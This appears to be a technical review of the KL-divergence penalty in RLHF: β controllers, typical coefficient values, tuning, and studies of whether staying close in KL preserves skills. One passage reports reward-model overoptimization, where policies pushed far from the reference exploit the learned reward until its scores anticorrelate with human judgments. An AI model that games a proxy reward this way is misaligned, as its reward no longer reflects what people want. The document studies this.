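$$\beta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\beta/2 & \text{if } d<d_{\mathrm{target}}/1.5\\ 2\beta & \text{if } d>1.5\,d_{\mathrm{target}}\\ \beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

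"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports that the algorithm is not very sensitive to the numbers 1.5 and 2, which were chosen by rule of thumb. The starting β hardly matters either, because the rule soon corrects it. In the paper's robotics tests, the adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74 as the target varied tenfold, while fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10 scored between 0.62 and 0.72. The rule was therefore only slightly better than a well-chosen constant.

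Ziegler and colleagues wanted to control the total distance from a frozen reference, and for a different reason. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. This made the runs hard to compare, because a policy that drifts further can earn more reward simply by drifting. Their controller computes a relative error, limits it to 20% in either direction, and adjusts β in proportion:

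$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

For example, suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 3/6, or 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The update then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.02. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after about 35 updates, since 1.02 to the 35th power is 2.0. With the same target, PPO's rule would double β in a single update once the KL exceeded 9.

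The slower rule suits a KL measured against a frozen reference, because the policy may need many updates to move back toward the reference after β rises. A rule that kept doubling β during that time would overshoot badly. PPO's KL doesn't have this delay because it starts again from zero at each update, so a new β has its full effect straight away.

Even the slow rule can overshoot. At the start of training the KL is zero, so the error is at its lower limit and β falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to approach the target, β will have fallen to 13% of its starting value by then. The KL may then exceed the target, and β needs about 100 more updates at its maximum rate of increase to recover. Noise in the measured KL makes this worse, although the clip limits the effect of any one bad batch.

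Later versions change how quickly β moves or limit its range. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally uses a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1, so β can double in about 18 updates. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits using rewards from automatic validation, multiplies β by the exponential of a constant times the error in nats and keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. Lambert points to work by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) that used full PID controllers for this kind of multiplier. A PID controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and the rate-of-change term can damp oscillation.

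### β as the price of a nat

Both rules approximate a standard method for constrained optimization. Suppose the goal is to maximize reward while keeping the KL at or below a limit κ. The usual approach introduces a Lagrange multiplier β and works with

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,(\mathrm{KL}-\kappa).$$

For a given β, the term βκ is constant, so the best policy is the same as under the ordinary KL penalty. One then finds the β at which the policy just meets the limit by raising β when the KL is too high and lowering it when the KL is too low. The textbook method adds a multiple of the error to β, whereas Ziegler's rule multiplies β by a positive factor, so β stays positive.

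At the solution, β equals the extra reward per additional nat of KL, for a small change in the KL limit. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimum at β = 1 has a KL of 0.12 nats, and allowing another 0.01 nats would raise the average reward by about 0.01. A developer can fix β and accept whatever KL results, or choose a target KL and use a controller that adjusts β to hold it there.

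The choice between a fixed β and a controller matters when the reward carries little information. Suppose a reward model's scores barely differ between responses, and the small differences are noise. If β is fixed and large compared with the noise, the policy stays near the reference. A controller keeps lowering β while the KL is below its target, until the noise is large compared with β and the policy drifts from the reference by fitting the noise. A minimum value for β, like the one in *PowerGenie*, limits this drift.

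A controller also regulates only the amount of drift, not which skills the policy loses as it drifts. A KL of 6 nats might come from a warmer tone in one policy and from a habit of skipping arithmetic steps in another, and a controller would treat both the same way. Matching KL across seeds makes their rewards easier to compare, but each run could still have lost different skills.

### From controllers to small fixed values

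Ziegler and colleagues used their controller for only some of their experiments. They set targets of 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones, or about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token over 24 tokens. For summaries they used fixed coefficients. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also used a fixed β. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) chose its β "in an ad-hoc way". The researchers adjusted it by hand between runs, where a controller would adjust it during a run, to reach a KL range they considered reasonable.

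By 2024, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, most recent implementations had dropped the adaptive controller. Lambert writes that the developers of TRL, a popular open-source library for RLHF, removed theirs in a rewrite. He says developers who keep the penalty now use a small, fixed β.

There are several likely reasons for the change. A controller needs a target, a gain and a starting β, while a fixed penalty needs only β. A controller also has little time to adjust β in a short run. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes PPO runs of 200 to 400 updates, and the released PPO model from AlpacaFarm, a research platform for RLHF, was trained for only 20. In 20 updates, Ziegler's rule could raise β by at most 49%. Also, if responses double in length during training, a fixed target for the KL of whole responses allows half as much drift per token.

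Better reward models have probably reduced the need for a strong penalty too, because some extra drift does less harm when the reward model is harder to exploit. Developers who compare checkpoints on benchmarks can also reject a run that has drifted too far.

RLHF experiments from 2025 still use small constants. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a default of 0.05, taken from earlier work, and *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses 0.02 and 0.03.

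| Source | Status | Training | β or KL target | Form of the penalty and reward scale, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | History (2019) | RLHF | Targets of 6 and 10 nats for style; fixed 0.1 and 0.03 for summaries | k1 for the whole response, in the reward; scores with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | History (2020) | RLHF | 0.05 | k1 for the whole response, in the reward; human-written summaries average 0 |
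| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | History (2021) | RLHF | 0.02 for most runs | Human demonstrations average 0 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | History (2022) | RLHF | Best results at about 0.01 to 0.02 | k1 in the reward |
| *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* | History (2023) | RLHF with low-rank adapters | 0.02 | Several estimators, in the reward |
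| *Llama 2* | History (2023) | RLHF | 0.01 for 7B and 13B models; 0.005 for 34B and 70B | Log-odds scores, whitened |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | History (2024) | RLHF | 0.05; 0.0325 with larger reward models | k1 at each token, in the reward; scores not normalized |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Recent (2025) | RLHF, mostly with simulated labelers | 0.05 | Reverse KL |
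| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | Recent (2025) | RLHF | 0.02 and 0.03 | |
| open-instruct, as described by Lambert | Current (2026) | Open post-training code | 0.05 | In the loss |
| GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, as described by Lambert | Current (2026) | Reinforcement learning with tool use | 0 | No penalty |
| *PowerGenie* | Current (2026) | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks on circuits | Adaptive, within bounds | Exact KL over all possible next steps |

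The positive fixed values run from 0.005 to 0.1, but the rows differ in reward scale and in where the penalty is applied, so a larger value does not necessarily mean a stronger penalty.

These values are very small, judging by the optimum they imply. *Llama 2* whitens the scores, which rescales them to unit variance. At a β of 0.005, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a response by e^200 relative to one that scores one standard deviation lower. A run of a few hundred updates does not come close to that optimum. In practice, a small β mainly slows the drift, and the learning rate and the length of the run strongly influence where the policy ends up.

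### Tuning in practice

A developer usually trains several policies with different values of β and plots each one's reward against its KL from the reference. The curve shows how much reward a method obtains for a given amount of drift. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses such curves to compare a new algorithm with PPO on Reddit summaries and a dialogue dataset, then has a language model judge the outputs at each value of β.

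Comparing methods at a single β can mislead. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes and measures KL from the previous round's policy, which weakens the penalty. To check whether the weaker penalty explained the method's gains, the paper also tunes β for ordinary PPO. Tuning improved PPO's results, but the method still reached a higher score and a better balance of reward and KL.

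The learned reward cannot be used to choose β, because weakening the penalty nearly always raises that reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* demonstrated the problem with policies trained against an early reward model at a range of β values, including one policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

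Researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality. Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings and found that results were best with β between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2. Human ratings are expensive, so many experiments instead use a "gold" reward model, a second model that stands in for human raters and is not used to train the policy. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* chose its two values after a minimal search because they gave some improvement in the gold score. A search like this measures success at the training task and provides little information about other skills.

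*Unpacking DPO and PPO* evaluated a 13-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO at β values from 0.01 to 0.05, on knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Overall performance fell sharply as β shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters. It held up better with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, for which the best β was also lower.

The researchers attribute this to larger reward models being harder to overoptimize. That is plausible, but they did not normalize the scores, so a difference in scale could also have contributed. If the larger model's scores varied less, the same β would have been a stronger penalty, and the best β would have been lower for that reason alone. However, they report that PPO was quite robust to differences in reward range, which suggests that scale is not the whole explanation.

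The best β also depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, the lowest β scored highest. The researchers attribute this to the reward models having learned from GPT-4's preferences. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell at low β. The researchers conclude that tuning β can partly control the alignment tax. But they compared runs at different β, so a lower GSM8K score could mean that the model gained less from training rather than that it lost a skill it had before.

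Stopping early is the other main control. *Llama 2* used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. When *Unpacking DPO and PPO* extended its best run to three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a minimum length, peaked halfway through the first pass, and GSM8K scores peaked at the end of it. MMLU scores barely changed. A developer who watched only AlpacaEval 2 would have trained for too long by the measures of IFEval and GSM8K. The paper therefore recommends using a broad variety of benchmarks.

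### Low-rank adapters

Some runs seem to need little or no KL penalty because the training method already restricts the policy. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's weight matrices and trains small corrections to them, each the product of two thin matrices. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* applied LoRA to the PPO stage of RLHF for LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. The corrections covered only the attention layers and had 16.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model.

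The researchers trained each version three times, with β at 0.02 where there was a penalty. Language models judged the responses to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 46.7% with the standard k1 penalty, 47.5% with k1 clamped at zero, 48.2% with no penalty, and 49.0% with k3. The best result, 49.8%, came from a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the policy and the reference each with the average of the two. Removing the KL penalty therefore did no harm by this measure, but it let the policy move much further from the reference. After 180 updates, the KL was about six times as large without a penalty as with k1.

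Win rates in these runs still depended on the KL, peaking between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token and falling beyond that. Below 0.16 nats per token, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. To test larger values, the researchers trained a policy to increase its KL, and the reward levelled off or fell. They suggest watching the ratio of reward to the square root of the KL as a warning of overoptimization. Most versions reached their best win rate after about 100 updates, so stopping there provided some of the benefit that a penalty might have provided.

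They also tested factual accuracy by having each model write biographies of 183 people and measuring the proportion of its claims that were correct.

| Model | Correct claims | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 39.7% | 121 |
| PPO on all weights, with a KL penalty | 34.5% | 248 |
| PPO with LoRA and a KL penalty | 39.4% | 171 |
| PPO with LoRA and no KL penalty | 38.4% | 218 |

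The model with the KL penalty and full fine-tuning lost 5.2 percentage points, while the LoRA model without a penalty lost 1.3. This suggests that restricting which weights can change may protect factual accuracy better than a KL penalty does. However, the fully fine-tuned model was AlpacaFarm's released checkpoint, which came from a separate training run. It also wrote the longest biographies, which gave it more chances to make a false claim about a little-known person.

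The researchers did not run the experiment most relevant to ordinary RLHF, full fine-tuning without a KL penalty, because it was too expensive. They suspect that LoRA itself keeps the policy close enough to the reference, but they could not confirm this without that comparison. Their results support dropping the penalty for small adapters trained briefly on this kind of data, but don't show whether a fully fine-tuned model would do as well without it.

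## The case that staying close in KL preserves skills

A language model's skills are visible only in its answers. The basic argument for protecting them with KL divergence is that if training barely changes the probabilities of those answers, the model can still do what it could do before, however far its weights have moved. For any given set of prompts, this is close to a mathematical fact, because a small KL on those prompts allows only a small change in the average score on them.

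Distance between weights is a poor substitute for KL. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes many weights but no outputs, while a small change to a few weights near the output can alter every answer. Some older methods for reducing forgetting penalize changes to weights. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, penalizes a change more heavily if the weight matters more to the old tasks. People who favor KL regard such methods as approximations to a KL penalty.

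Nobody can measure KL on every prompt that a general-purpose model's skills might involve. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that KL on the new task's prompts is enough to predict how much the model forgets elsewhere, which they call an "empirical forgetting law". If they are right, the KL that an RLHF run already records on its training prompts can also be used to predict forgetting.

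### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues began by comparing SFT with GRPO. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on three tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, using the same prompts. The GRPO runs were RLVR, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and their KL coefficient was zero.

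For the SFT runs on mathematics, the researchers sampled up to 16 responses per problem from DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model, and kept one with the right answer. They did the same with GPT-4o for the chemistry questions. SFT therefore trained Qwen on another model's responses, while GRPO trained it on its own.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested every trained model on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (academic knowledge), TruthfulQA (avoiding popular misconceptions), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and HumanEval (writing code).

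A high learning rate can make any method forget, so the researchers varied the learning rate and other settings instead of comparing single runs. They plotted each model's new-task accuracy against its benchmark performance and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Their published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO, which should have helped SFT, since more attempts give more chances of a good trade-off.

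GRPO still caused less forgetting than SFT. As its accuracy on the new task rose, benchmark performance stayed nearly flat. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing benchmark performance, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old skills while accuracy on the new task was modest, but lost them quickly as it rose further. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, which they trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

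A model can score lower on a benchmark without losing a skill, for example by giving the right answer in a format the test doesn't accept. To look for changes that go beyond answer format, the researchers compared how the original and fine-tuned models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. They used a similarity score based on which paragraphs each model places near one another. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT. A formatting problem would not explain the change in the SFT models, though a change in representation does not necessarily destroy a skill.

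### KL as a predictor

None of this shows that KL accounts for the difference. Testing that requires many runs, some of them trained until they stop improving, which takes a lot of compute with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small task, ParityMNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network receives an image of a digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Like a request for an essay, the task has many good answers, and two networks can both score 100% while distributing their answers among the correct labels quite differently.

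The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. One version of SFT always used label 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. Another picked 0 or 4 at random for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded any label of the right parity. Each method produced about 500 results, using different learning rates, schedules and stopping points.

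When the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digit images, the SFT and reinforcement learning results fell on a single curve. The two SFT labelings had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but their curves of forgetting against KL coincided as well. A quadratic in forward KL had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers then tried other quantities in the same way:

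| Measure of change from the starting network | R² in ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
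| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

All the measures of change in weights and activations predicted forgetting much less accurately than KL did. Some networks whose weights changed a lot forgot less than others whose weights changed only a little. The Fisher-weighted measure scales each weight change by its importance to the old task, and it approximates KL on that task when the changes are small. It still predicted forgetting less accurately than KL on the new task did, perhaps because the changes were too large for the approximation to hold.

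The researchers also examined the popular explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a small fraction of the weights. They traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that rounding erases many small updates. Training with 32-bit numbers gave the same performance with no sparsity.

In the toy task, at least, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, with a score of 0.93, only 0.03 lower. This result matters because the standard RLHF penalty penalizes reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues give it too little attention when they conclude that no other measure approached forward KL.

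In the language models, the same kind of fit with forward KL had an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. This R² combines runs from both methods, which can raise it. If GRPO runs cluster at low KL with little forgetting and SFT runs cluster at high KL with a lot, a curve through the two clusters will fit well even if KL predicts little within either one. The matching curves for the two SFT labelings are better evidence that KL predicts forgetting within a method, but they come from the toy task, as does the comparison with rival measures.

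Other researchers have since found the same pattern in models that had already been through RLHF. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), such models' reward-model scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as further fine-tuning increased their per-token KL from the starting model. *GFT* (2026), which proposes an alternative to SFT, uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. However, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found this relationship between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often the opposite on another, with only six runs in each comparison.

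### The oracle test

KL could predict forgetting well without causing it. Reinforcement learning might protect skills in some other way that also keeps KL low, such as by learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by giving SFT the best possible labels. With those labels, SFT should forget no more than reinforcement learning if the resulting distribution is what matters, but it should still forget more if the algorithm matters.

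ParityMNIST is simple enough to calculate the best labels exactly. Among all distributions that are always correct, the one closest to the starting network keeps the network's probabilities for the correct labels, scaled up to sum to one. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. The closest correct distribution gives each even label 0.2, and its reverse KL from the starting network is 0.11 nats. The reverse KL is 1.02 nats for choosing evenly between 0 and 4, and 1.71 for always answering 0. All three policies have perfect accuracy, but the last is about 16 times as far from the starting network as the first.

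Shenfeld and colleagues define the oracle with forward KL, which is infinite for any policy that gives zero probability to a label the starting network allows. This problem is only technical, because if the policy must leave some tiny fixed probability on wrong labels, minimizing KL in either direction gives the same proportions among the correct ones.

SFT on labels drawn from this oracle distribution retained more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did, and had the best trade-off of any method tested. In a second test, the researchers trained one network with reinforcement learning, then used SFT to train another on its outputs. The second network matched the first on both tasks, within noise. SFT can therefore preserve skills as well as reinforcement learning when its training data come from a distribution close to the original model's.

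This is the strongest evidence in the paper that KL affects retention rather than just correlating with it, because the researchers deliberately changed the target distribution and forgetting changed as predicted. But the test required a smaller change than a new task for a language model usually does. The original training labeled each digit with a random choice among all the labels of the right parity. The oracle labels have nearly the same distribution, so SFT on them was close to continuing the original training.

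### Why reinforcement learning might stay close by itself

The GRPO runs stayed near the starting model without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own samples and give a mathematical explanation that begins with rejection sampling.

Let p be the model's distribution over a finite set of responses, and let the reward R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Rejection sampling draws responses from p and discards the wrong ones. The lemma states that the resulting distribution is the closest to p, in reverse KL, of all the distributions that are always correct:

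$$q_{\mathrm{RS}}=\arg\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)]=1.$$

The proof takes one line. Let S be the set of correct responses. For any q that gives only correct responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is p restricted to the correct responses, the distribution that rejection sampling produces.

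The lemma also gives the smallest KL that allows perfect accuracy, −log p(S). This is 0.69 nats for a prompt the model already answers correctly half the time and 6.9 nats for one it gets right once in a thousand attempts. On this view, teaching a model something it can almost do already should put few other skills at risk, fewer than teaching it something it almost never does.

The theorem extends this from one round of filtering to a whole training run. Each round has two steps. The first finds the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy, which is the filtered one. The second moves the policy as close to that distribution as the model family allows. According to the theorem, policy-gradient training with a binary reward follows this procedure and converges to

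$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, P* is the set of distributions that are always correct, and Π is the set of policies that the model can represent. Of all the perfect policies available, training would select the nearest.

The theorem assumes that Π is a convex family. The detailed version in the appendix requires an exponential family with at least one member that is always correct. It also requires the second step of each round to be exact, or its errors to add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form such a family, so the network may not reach the nearest solution.

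The condition on the second step is also hard to meet, because the theorem assumes a nearly complete step and ordinary training takes a small gradient step. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.5. The nearest perfect policy keeps the correct answers at their original ratio of 4 to 1. Plain gradient ascent on the three logits (the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities) increases the logit of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so the more common answer gains faster. By the time the policy is 99% accurate, the odds between the correct answers are about 30 to 1. The policy is still fairly close to its starting point, but its reverse KL is 0.76 nats, when 0.64 would have been enough for the same accuracy.

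The binary reward matters most for RLHF. When many responses tie for the highest reward, many policies are optimal, and training can converge to the one closest to the starting policy. With a binary reward, the optimum of the penalized objective approaches this same policy, which is the starting policy restricted to correct responses, as β shrinks toward zero. In theory, then, an explicit penalty in RLVR adds little to what sampling from the model already does.

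Reward models rarely produce ties, so without a penalty the optimal policy in RLHF always gives the highest-scoring response, however far that is from the initial policy. An RLHF run may still stay close because it is short or its learning rate is low, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will. If closeness preserves skills, the penalty matters more in RLHF than in RLVR.

### Whether adding a penalty has the same effect

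*RL's Razor* shows that models with low KL kept their skills, but the KL was low because of the training data, the learning rate and the length of training. None of the language-model runs included a penalty. The paper lists GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 among its methods for ParityMNIST, but does not discuss the results separately. A penalty might lower KL on the training prompts without preserving other skills. Testing whether it preserves them requires experiments that vary the penalty itself.

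The best-known experiment of this kind is *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which trained a network to play Minecraft by imitating people in online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. This requires a long sequence of steps, such as cutting wood, building a furnace and smelting iron. The pretrained network had seen people do the later steps, but those skills earn no reward until the agent has mastered the earlier ones, and training can erase the later skills before then.

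The researchers therefore added a forward KL loss toward the frozen pretrained policy. Its coefficient started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each iteration, halving about every 1,400 iterations. They chose this schedule because they had found that a high coefficient prevented the agent from learning the task and a low one failed to protect its skills.

With the KL loss, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers think the agent probably lost skills it would need later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while learning to chop wood.

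The difference is large, but forgetting may not be the whole cause. Each version had only one training run, and the version without the KL loss used a learning rate about one-seventh as high, because it performed even worse at the standard rate. The KL loss also replaced the usual bonus for random exploration. It encouraged the agent to try things a human player might try, which could have helped it find the next reward even if no skill had been at risk. Also, the skills were later steps of the task the agent was being trained on, whereas a chat model's RLHF reward may never depend on its ability to translate.

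In a recent robotics experiment, a KL term helped without preventing any forgetting. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) trained OpenVLA using PPO with a penalty toward an SFT model. After a million steps, success in unfamiliar conditions was 77% with the penalty and 64% without it. The policy did not start from the SFT model, and the penalty pulled it toward skills it had yet to learn, so the gain reflects faster learning.

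*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the closest test in language models. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with verifiable rewards, then on general chat with a learned reward model, so the second stage was a form of RLHF. They then measured how much mathematical skill the models had kept. In the table, 100 means that a model kept all the mathematics performance it had before chat training, and 0 means that it lost as much as the model trained without a KL penalty. Each score is an average over three sets of mathematics problems.

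| Penalty during chat training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 73 | 45 |

Forward KL prevented roughly half to three-quarters of the skill loss at every model size, and the models still achieved 93% to 102% of the unpenalized run's gain in chat. This is direct evidence that a KL penalty can preserve a skill during training against a reward model. Reverse KL helped the two smaller models but made forgetting much worse in the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. The largest model's negative score may overstate the harm, because the scale exaggerates differences where the unpenalized run lost little. Still, that model lost more than twice as much with reverse KL as with no penalty on all three sets of problems.

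The researchers searched for coefficients on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and chose 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL. Because the two penalties differed in strength as well as direction, these results do not show that forward KL is better in general.

More importantly, neither penalty was the standard RLHF penalty. The researchers computed KL on 512 prompts from the earlier mathematics training and applied no penalty to the chat prompts. With forward KL, this amounts to training the model on its own earlier answers to mathematics problems while it learns to chat. The method protects a skill that the developer has identified in advance and has prompts for. The standard penalty has to protect mathematics through the chat prompts alone, and this experiment did not test whether it can.

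*Where to Look* (2026) varied the strength of an ordinary KL penalty. A model first learned through SFT to explore a scene until it reached a target viewpoint, then continued training with GRPO. Its success rate fell from 24.8% after SFT to 15.0% with β at 0.05, and to 9.4% with β at 0.01. The stronger penalty preserved more of what SFT had taught, although the model still lost about two-fifths of its success rate.

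Other experiments found little or no benefit from the penalty. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained a model on a series of tasks with GRPO. Removing the penalty did not reduce the model's final average accuracy, though training became unstable on the later tasks. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), the penalty improved GRPO's results slightly, by less than the error bars. If sampling from the model's own distribution already keeps KL low, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, a penalty would add little in runs like these.

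That explanation doesn't cover SFT, which doesn't tend to stay close in KL and so should benefit most from a penalty. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added reverse KL to SFT of Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones sometimes reduced what the model learned without restoring its earlier skills.

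## The case that the penalty preserves skills only in part

A KL penalty can slow the loss of skills without stopping it, and a coefficient β large enough to stop the loss may also keep the model from learning what the training was meant to teach. The evidence comes mainly from experiments that raise β and measure both the old skills and the reward. The earliest is from the 2022 InstructGPT work. Its models are long out of date, but it tested the ordinary RLHF penalty on ordinary RLHF prompts, which few later experiments on forgetting have done.

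### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of InstructGPT. One, PPO, used the reward model and a KL penalty with β set to 0.02. The other, PPO-ptx, also trained on pretraining text. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 and BLEU both measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer or translation.

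| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO with KL penalty | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, a dialogue about a passage (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
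| WSC, working out what a pronoun refers to (accuracy, %) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (accuracy, %) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST, sentiment of a sentence (accuracy, %) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

The plain PPO model scored about a quarter lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and a third lower on translation, but it scored higher on RTE and the same on SST.

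PPO started from a different model than the SFT model in the table. Its starting model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty, went through the labelers' examples twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The SFT model in the table went through them 16 times and still scored far above the PPO model on passage questions and translation, so PPO probably caused most of the loss at this size. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuADv2, the SFT model 46.6 and the PPO model 48.1, so PPO may have added little to a loss that SFT had already caused.

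Some of the measured loss may also come from a change in style. The evaluation cut each written answer at the first line break and used F1 to compare its words with a reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in full, helpful sentences scores lower on F1 even if its answer is correct. Wording is less likely to explain the drops on HellaSwag and WSC, which are scored by accuracy.

### Raising the coefficient

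Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a heavier KL penalty could repair the losses. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model without any pretraining text and tried values of β evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to 2.0, 100 times their usual setting. In this sweep they measured KL from GPT-3 itself, so damage inherited from an SFT reference cannot explain the losses.

DROP and SQuADv2 scores did not fully recover at any value of β. At high values, the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly, so a penalty that large would have removed much of the benefit of RLHF without eliminating the regressions. Measuring KL from PPO's starting model gave similar results.

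This is a little surprising, because the optimal policy under a very heavy penalty is almost the same as the reference. By the earlier bound, if the reward could rise by 2 units, the optimal policy at a β of 2 would be within 1 nat of GPT-3 over a whole response. A policy this close to GPT-3 should show very little regression from it.

There are two likely explanations. The runs may have stopped well short of the optimum, since PPO started from a fine-tuned model and had only about 500 batches to move back toward GPT-3. Alternatively, the policy may have come close to GPT-3 on the customer prompts in the training set but remained different on DROP and SQuADv2, where the penalty was never applied. The sweep doesn't show which explanation is correct. Either way, the result counts against the claim that developers can remove the alignment tax in practice by turning up β.

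### Mixing in pretraining text

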